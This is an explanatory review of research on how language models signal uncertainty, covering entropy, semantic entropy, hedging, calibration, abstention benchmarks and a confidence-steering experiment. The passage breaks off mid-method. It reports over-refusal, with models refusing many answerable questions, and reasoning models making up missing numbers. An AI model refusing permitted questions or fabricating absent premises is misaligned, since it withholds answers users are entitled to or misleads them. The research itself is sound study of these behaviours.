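# Do large language models behave differently when they are unsure, and which internal signals show it?

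## What does it mean for a language model to be unsure?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use models of this kind. People often ask these assistants questions that the model cannot answer correctly, either because it never learned the fact or because the question has no correct answer. In ordinary speech, "unsure" covers both situations, though they call for different replies. Researchers look for signs of either one in the text a model writes, in the probabilities it computes for that text, and in the intermediate numbers it uses to compute those probabilities.

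### From prompt to probability

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. They come from a fixed vocabulary that typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned in training. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer, and the embedding is the token's first hidden state.

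The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to 126 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer changes them in two steps. The attention step brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It uses several attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives the current token and every earlier one an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1, based on how well certain learned vectors match. The head then collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same embedding whether the sentence is about a river or money, but ends up with very different vectors because attention has mixed in the neighbouring words. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately.

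Both steps add to the hidden state and never overwrite it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes every component of the network as reading from it and writing back to it.

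To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, $h_L$, rescales it (the LN below, for layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$. This gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L)).$$

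The software can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get different answers on different runs. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

Softmax always distributes all of the probability across the vocabulary, which has no special token for "no answer exists". A reply such as "I don't know" is therefore another string of tokens that competes for probability with strings that look like answers. The model computes a hidden state for every prompt token at every layer before it produces the first token of a reply, so researchers can examine how it processes a question before it starts to answer.

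Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model to act as an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies, on people's preferences between replies, and increasingly on problems whose answers a program can check.

### How confident is an answer?

A model can spread its next-token probabilities over many options without being unsure of a fact. Barolo suggests that after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", simply because the sentence could go many ways. Probability can also be divided among different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model can name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The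 capital of France is Paris".

Answer confidence is the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives. Researchers usually calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products whether or not the model is unsure, so researchers often take the nth root for an answer of n tokens. In this example, the cube root is about 0.71. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample many replies to the same question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence.

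*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to its answer from two other expressions of confidence, which are stating a figure in words ("I am 80% sure") and hedging or declining to answer. These need not agree. A model may assign its answer a low probability and still phrase it without any sign of doubt, and the user normally sees only the text.

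### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model may correctly answer "Canberra" or wrongly answer "Sydney". If someone asks what year Australia moved its capital to Sydney, any year is wrong because no such move took place. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates these three outcomes: a correct answer, a wrong answer to an answerable question, and any answer to an unanswerable one. More knowledge would reduce mistakes like "Sydney", but it would help with the question about the move only if it led the model to reject the question.

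A model can abstain instead of answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly as any response that refrains from directly answering, including "I don't know", a request for details, or an explanation of what is wrong with the question. Abstaining is the right response to an unanswerable question and is better than giving a wrong answer, but it deprives the user of a correct answer when the model would have given one.

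Some questions are unanswerable because they are flawed or lack needed information, while others are answerable but a particular model gets them wrong. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) build their test on this difference in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. They label flawed or incomplete questions in advance, but identify a model's own limits only by running it and seeing which answerable questions it fails. The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact could look it up, while a model given an incomplete question should ask the user for the missing information.

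### Five sources of doubt

The simplest case is missing knowledge. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, give the example of a search query asking when the second season of the TV series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The question is clear and has an answer, September 11, 2018, but a model that never learned this date is unsure.

Missing context is different because the material given to the model lacks a fact needed to answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not stated and veterinary knowledge cannot supply. Which of the two cases a question falls into can depend on the task. Asai and Choi's DVD query counts as unanswerable in the dataset they studied because the accompanying Wikipedia page does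 not contain the date, but it would be an ordinary factual question if a model were asked it without a page.

A question can also rest on a false premise. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" wrongly assumes that power plants store current. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) argues that correcting the assumption is a useful response to such questions. They can still be called unanswerable, because they have no acceptable direct answer and a correction counts as abstention in the broad sense.

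Some requests are impossible by formal rules. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses the cotangent of −540° as an example. Cotangent is cosine divided by sine, and the sine of −540° is zero, so the expression has no value. Anyone can check this from the definition, without consulting a source or knowing who asked. Formal cases are attractive for experiments because they can be checked this way, and because changing one number can turn an impossible problem into a solvable one that looks almost the same.

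Finally, a question may be a matter of opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes the question of whether one would rather be shot into space or explore the depths of the sea. People's answers depend on their preferences, so there is no correct answer for a model to give.

Other lists use different categories. Kirichenko and colleagues add stale questions, whose answers may have changed since the model's training, and questions whose intention is unclear. Technical terms are used even less consistently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense follow the statistical tradition, in which "epistemic" uncertainty is the model's own lack of knowledge and "aleatoric" uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. Du and Hu, however, call a question "epistemically" unanswerable when the supplied passage doesn't settle it, which is a case of missing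 context. They also warn against grouping false premises, missing context and formal impossibility together, because a finding about one may not hold for another.

### The main test sets

Three collections of questions supply much of the evidence on unanswerability. SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests missing context. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid online workers to write 53,775 questions that a given paragraph does not answer, though it contains something that looks like an answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against whale hunting without naming it, and a question asks for the name; the tempting wrong answer is the "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which the same sentence mentions. (The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had a dedicated output for the probability that a question was unanswerable,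 something the standard next-token machinery of a chat model lacks.)

Yin and colleagues' SelfAware dataset contains 1,032 questions without a determinate answer and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions come from websites such as Quora and concern unsettled science, the future, philosophy and personal taste, along with some arithmetic problems that don't give enough information to solve. The answerable questions come from existing trivia and reading datasets, so the two groups also differ in style.

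CREPE avoids much of that difference. Its roughly 8,400 questions all come from one Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter contain a false premise. Yu and colleagues' annotators found the false premises with help from the most upvoted reply to each question. The labels are less clear-cut than those for a cotangent, because readers can disagree about what a questioner was assuming.

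### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 10 percentage points.

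A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. A test that leaves out unanswerable questions also cannot show whether confidence falls on them, as it should, since every direct answer to such a question counts as wrong.

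Researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a score meant to be high for unanswerable questions might give three unanswerable questions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answerable ones 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three answerable scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than two, so the score orders seven of the nine possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

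AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered. Halving all six scores would leave it at 0.78, although they would mean something different as probabilities. AUROC also doesn't provide a threshold for deciding when to answer and when to abstain. Its value depends on which groups are being compared, so a score that separates correct answers from wrong ones well may do poorly at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

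### Reading the internal state

Researchers use probes to find out whether hidden states carry information about a question. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that learns to predict a property from hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017. To probe for answerability, a researcher runs a model on a few hundred questions labeled "answerable" or "unanswerable", saves the hidden state of the last prompt token at some layer, and fits the probe to predict the label. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

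The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a state lies. Subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones also gives a direction, without fitting a classifier.

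When a probe fails, the information may be missing or may be in a form too complicated for that probe to read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. More powerful probes reduce this problem, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a concern that a complex probe may work out for itself something the network never uses. Even a simple probe can succeed by detecting a surface cue, which is a giveaway in the wording. For example, if the unanswerable questions in a dataset are mostly philosophical and the answerable ones mostly trivia, a probe can score well by detecting philosophy.

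Even when a probe succeeds on a fair dataset, the information it detects may not affect the reply. For example, a hidden state might reveal whether a question began with a capital letter, even if this makes no difference to the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model makes causal use of it. Du and Hu therefore use "the model knows" to mean only that the information can be read from the model's internal state, and the phrase has that meaning from here on. It does not imply that the model is aware of the information or will act on it when it replies.

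## What changes in a model's answers when it is unsure?

When a model is unsure, its next-token probabilities may spread over more options, its repeated answers to the same question may disagree, and its text may contain hedges, a refusal, or more words than the question needs. Researchers can measure these signs without looking at hidden states. Because they can't observe uncertainty directly, they judge each sign by how well it separates wrong answers from correct ones, or unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

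### Probability spread over more tokens

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. For next-token probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, natural logarithms give it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Suppose a model answers a four-option question with a single letter. If it gives one letter a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it gives each letter 25%, the entropy is 2 bits.

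Multiple-choice questions suit measurements of confidence because each answer is a single letter, so differences in wording don't affect the result. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence in 23 model variants of up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probability of the chosen letter was the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement among ten samples, the hedges in the model's wording, and the percentage confidence the model stated.

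Token probabilities lost their advantage when some of the models had to answer in their own words, where the choice of phrasing also affected the probabilities. The average probability of the answer's tokens then had a poor expected calibration error of 0.537, slightly worse than the similarly poor 0.490 for hedges. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally made letter probabilities better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones but worse calibrated.

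Small models can show almost no spread in their token probabilities even when they are wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that they tend to skip reasoning and reply in two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999. In one example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose D on a question whose answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Yet five repeated samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A letter with a probability above 0.999 would come up in nearly every draw, so these two results can hardly describe the same probabilities. The samples presumably came from different settings, such as a higher temperature. The example still shows how much a model's apparent certainty can depend on how the researcher measures it.

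### Disagreement between repeated samples

Asking the same question several times gets around differences in wording, provided that the researcher compares what the answers mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question. A second model then checked pairs of answers to see whether each implied the other, and answers that did so went into one group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the probabilities of these groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, a group's probability is its share of the samples. With $K$ samples, of which $n_k$ fall into group $k$,

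$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{K} \log \frac{n_k}{K}.$$

If all ten samples have one meaning, the only group has probability 1, and since log 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. If the samples split 5/3/2 over three meanings, it is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats}.$$

Ten samples with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

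Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. Asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the last hidden state reached 0.687. A version of the measure that only counts the answers in each group worked about as well as one that also uses their probabilities, so the method can be applied to models that provide only text output. It requires generating ten answers per question and comparing them with each other.

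The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The step put these replies in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the full date, so the model looked unsure even though its answers were consistent.

A more basic limit of semantic entropy is that it depends only on the sizes of the groups. Ten samples that all name Sydney as Australia's capital give 0, as do ten that name Canberra or ten refusals. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same point with a model that repeats one wrong answer five times, which the measure treats as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one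 run and incorrectly on the next. A misconception that the model learned from its training data doesn't count as a confabulation because it isn't arbitrary.

Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's false answers to SQuAD questions were identical in all ten samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used semantic entropy to separate wrong answers from correct ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be useful. *HACK* (2025) found more confidently repeated errors in Mistral models at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

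### Hedging words

Hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" are the sign of doubt most familiar to users and the easiest to count. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) used a fixed list to count hedge words in replies from Llama 2 models. They tested whether the count could reveal unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset. With a threshold on the number of hedges, they flagged nearly 50% of the unanswerable questions but wrongly refused 10% of the answerable ones.

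They also compared hedge counts with the statistical measures. The AUROC values below are for the post-trained chat versions of Llama 2. The middle column shows the average over five sets of answerable questions.

| Sign of doubt | Wrong vs. correct answers | Unanswerable vs. answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over sampled wordings | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Low answer confidence | 0.67 | 0.48 |
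| Number of hedge words | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Hedge counts were the best guide to unanswerable questions but nearly useless for finding wrong answers, while the statistical measures showed the opposite pattern. This is an early hint that low confidence and unanswerability may be separate signals. However, the 0.75 for hedge counts may partly reflect how people write about certain subjects. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are about philosophy or the future, and people often use "may" and "could" when writing about these subjects. A model could imitate this hedging without detecting that the questions have no answer.

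An earlier study is consistent with the weak result for wrong answers. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that, apart from outright refusals, models' replies to answerable questions rarely included hedges unless the prompt asked for them. Replies that sounded surer were not consistently more accurate.

When a model is told to hedge, its hedges may not track its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They allowed for a model using hedges in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with 90% confidence, for instance, a reader could learn what the word meant for that model, even though people use it differently. To measure a model's confidence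 in each sentence of a reply, they sampled more replies to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

Within one dataset, each hedge corresponded to a fairly stable level of confidence. The average confidence for a hedge, calculated on one set of questions, predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset the error rose for every model, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Average confidence also differed little between hedges. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1.

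Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from sentences without any hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences. Whether a model hedges is therefore somewhat informative, and much more so than whether it chooses "probably" or "I think".

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence various expressions conveyed, and used the replies to convert models' hedges into probabilities. These probabilities were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated outright, which tended to be multiples of five. Both methods gave some confidence scores below 25% on four-option questions, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

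### How often do models abstain?

A model's rate of abstention on unanswerable questions means little alone, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Liu and colleagues therefore also reported refusals of answerable questions. Their unanswerable questions contained false premises or invented things, such as animals that don't exist. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested in 2023, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 7B refused about 7% of each, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question was answerable. The chat version refused 25.5% and 10.1%, which suggests that post-training produces much of this behaviour.

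AbstentionBench widened the test to 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on it, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each abstained when it should. A small Llama model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a short set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on medical questions with missing patient details. Llama 3.1's average was almost the same at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

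Training models to reason made them less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics, where such training helps most with answerable problems. For some tests, the researchers took school word problems and deleted everything but the final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing numbers. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

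*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, because the model must also give the right reason for refusing. The benchmark starts from questions that leading models could answer from a supplied text. Language models then altered the question or the text in one of 176 ways. For example, one original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version says only "the company", and the text has an added sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so it is unclear which company is meant. Some changes are deliberately too slight to matter, and the model should still answer those questions. Four models had to approve each item, and a human expert who checked a sample accepted 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

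Of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet did best with a single document, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents it did so in only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, in 47.4%. These figures understate how often models refuse, because they count only refusals for the right reason. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it named the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals. Models often defaulted to "missing information" as the reason. When a text contained information at the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income, they gave that reason 82% of the time on average.

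In RefusalBench, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of thinking improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. This doesn't contradict the 24% loss in AbstentionBench, which came from comparing models with different training, whereas RefusalBench varied how long a single model could think. The RefusalBench prompts also listed the possible reasons for refusing, which may offset some of the tendency to answer regardless. The percentages from both benchmarks describe systems from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released more capable successors. Since greater size and accuracy did not bring better abstention in the older models, there is reason to test the newer ones directly rather than assume they have improved.

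### Do models refuse the right questions?

A cautious prompt can make a model refuse more often without making it better at refusing the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Refusal Index to measure this ability separately from the refusal rate. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means that the two probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

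A single run doesn't reveal either probability, so the method estimates the correlation from two. In the first run, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, new instructions forbid refusal, and the model has to answer the questions it refused before. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong. The method assumes that two hidden scores with a joint normal distribution lie behind these outcomes, one for refusal and one for error. It finds the correlation $\rho$ that makes the four counts most likely and converts it into a rank correlation:

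$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

For example, suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. If it would get 10 of the 20 it refused wrong, its refusals are no better than random and the index is 0. If it would get 18 of them wrong, $\rho$ is about 0.71 and the index about 0.69.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models and, on five of them, varied how strongly the prompt encouraged refusal. The standard deviation of the refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index, so more caution produced more refusals of about the same quality. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models, and the model's developer mattered more. Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than their accuracy would predict.

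The index also fell on questions without an answer. It averaged 0.48 on questions about facts from Wikipedia and 0.56 on questions with a misleading text, but was 0.24 when the text contradicted itself and 0.32 when the text lacked the answer. A forced reply to an unanswerable question can't be checked, so Pan and colleagues mixed these questions half and half with ordinary Wikipedia questions. The two lower figures describe that mixture and probably aren't precise scores for unanswerable questions. A correlation between refusals and errors also doesn't show that low confidence causes refusals. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the confidence itself.

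### Longer and repetitive text

Some models talk around an answer when they are unsure of it, as people often do. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three tokens and asked for replies as short as possible. They counted any longer reply as verbose. GPT-4 was verbose 50.40% of the time, Mistral 7B about 74%, and Llama 3 70B under 14%. Some replies repeated the question or listed several possible answers. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. Another gave the size of a dataset as "very large" instead of 3,029.

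Verbose replies contained less of the correct answer than concise ones. The gap reached 27.61 percentage points on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, even though the scoring counted only how many of the correct answer's words appeared, which favours longer replies. Verbose replies also showed more uncertainty on all five datasets, measured by token probabilities for open models and by disagreement between samples for closed ones. The three-token limit makes length easy to interpret here, whereas a long reply in ordinary conversation may just be thorough.

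Outright repetition occurs mainly in weaker models. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) describes it as one of several fallbacks a model uses when it lacks the knowledge to continue. In the simplest, the model repeats an earlier sequence word for word. In a more complex one, it follows a fixed pattern but changes the details, as in a list of near-identical sentences about different people. In the most complex, it produces fluent but false statements. Larger models use the more complex fallbacks. Loops are easy to spot, but they become less useful as a warning as models improve, because the fluent false statements that replace them look like any other answer.

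For reasoning models, length can also be measured by the number of tokens they write before answering. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, failed attempts were longer than successful ones across the ten best models. Difficulty could explain that result, since hard problems take more steps and produce more errors. Comparing several attempts at the same problem rules out this explanation. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites such a comparison on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. In 72% of the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, longer attempts were more likely to be wrong.

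Unusually short attempts can also signal a wrong answer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each attempt's length with the average length of correct attempts at the same question. On questions that the models solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or just below that average and fell for attempts that were much longer or much shorter. Length made little difference on questions that were easy for the models or too hard for them. A rule that treats every long attempt as doubtful would therefore miss errors in short attempts, and it would be of little use on questions that the model always fails.

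Missing information has a clearer effect on answer length. When a problem lacked a necessary premise, the reasoning models in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) produced two to four times as many tokens as on complete problems. Their responses kept returning to the question and included guesses about what the user had meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter replies to the same problems and pointed out the gap sooner. The reasoning models' responses often mentioned the missing premise early too, but continued without concluding that it was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the internal states of reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems even when the final reply does not abstain.

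## Does a model use its own confidence to decide whether to answer?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tests whether low confidence leads a model to abstain. In a four-phase experiment, the researchers measured confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, then changed it in one of them.

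The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for language models. Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 of them into multiple-choice questions with one correct option and three wrong ones. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The correct option is Sugeno, and the wrong ones vary in plausibility, from Kazuo Tanaka to "Golden Gate".

### Confidence without an option to abstain

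In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded each model's answer confidence for the option it chose.

The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers first calibrated them on a separate 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores $z$ by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax:

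$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(z/\tau).$$

Each model's $\tau$ was the value that gave the smallest expected calibration error. For GPT-4o, this value was 4.1. If the scores of two options differ by 4.1, their raw probabilities differ by a factor of about 60 and their rescaled probabilities by a factor of about 2.7. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the options. DeepSeek needed a $\tau$ of 29.3 because its raw probabilities were close to 1 even when it was often wrong.

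### The balance point between answering and abstaining

In the second phase, the models were given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and an instruction to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%, a small gain compared with the drop in its correct answers from 637 to 300.

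Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the first-phase confidence, and $D$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly, so a higher $D$ means an easier question. The slope $\beta_C$ is negative because higher confidence makes abstention less likely. Answering and abstaining are equally likely when the sum in the exponent is zero, since $e^0 = 1$ and the probability is then 1/2. Solving for $C$ gives the balance point:

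$$C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}.$$

In an illustrative case without the difficulty term, the intercept $\beta_0$ is 7.7 and the slope is −10, so the balance point is 7.7/10 = 0.77. At a confidence of 0.6, the sum is 7.7 − 6 = 1.7 and the probability of abstaining is about 0.85. At 0.9, the sum is −1.3 and the probability is about 0.21.

GPT-4o's actual slope was only about −4.9. With the same balance point, that slope would give abstention probabilities of about 0.70 at low confidence and 0.35 at high confidence, so the model would often answer despite low confidence or abstain despite high confidence. The other models had similar slopes, between −4.5 and −5.6, but balance points varied much more across the models.

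| Model | Share of questions on which it abstained | Fitted balance point |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | about 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.4% |

The figure for GPT-4o is less certain than the others. Kumaran and colleagues say it comes from a regression on confidence alone, but the coefficients they publish for that regression (2.746 and −4.871) give 0.56. A regression that also includes difficulty and other predictors gives about 0.77.

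### Difficulty and retrieval as rival explanations

Confidence could predict abstention because hard questions lead to both low confidence and abstention. Kumaran and colleagues therefore put confidence, difficulty and other possible predictors of abstention into one regression for GPT-4o. The others were a retrieval score, which measures how closely reference passages found by a search match the question, and ten numbers that summarize the question's meaning and wording. They standardized the predictors, so each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation. The effect was 0.99 for confidence, 0.11 for difficulty and 0.10 for the retrieval score.

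Confidence was clearly the best of these predictors, but it left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how well a regression fits the data. It is 0 for a regression that uses only the overall abstention rate and 1 for a perfect one. The regression on confidence alone scored 0.106, and the one on all the predictors together scored 0.139.

### Changing confidence inside the model

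Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs, to test whether this changes its behaviour. It requires access to the hidden states, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B for the third phase. To find a direction for confidence, they calculated a margin for each question in a separate set:

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_{\text{abstain}}.$$

The margin is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. They kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the steering vector would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They picked 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, and balanced the groups so that Gemma had chosen each option number about equally often. Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group. At each layer, the steering vector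 $v$ was the average hidden state of the last prompt token in the high-margin group minus the average in the low-margin group.

The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of the usual length of a hidden state, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2, and added it at one layer:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell.$$

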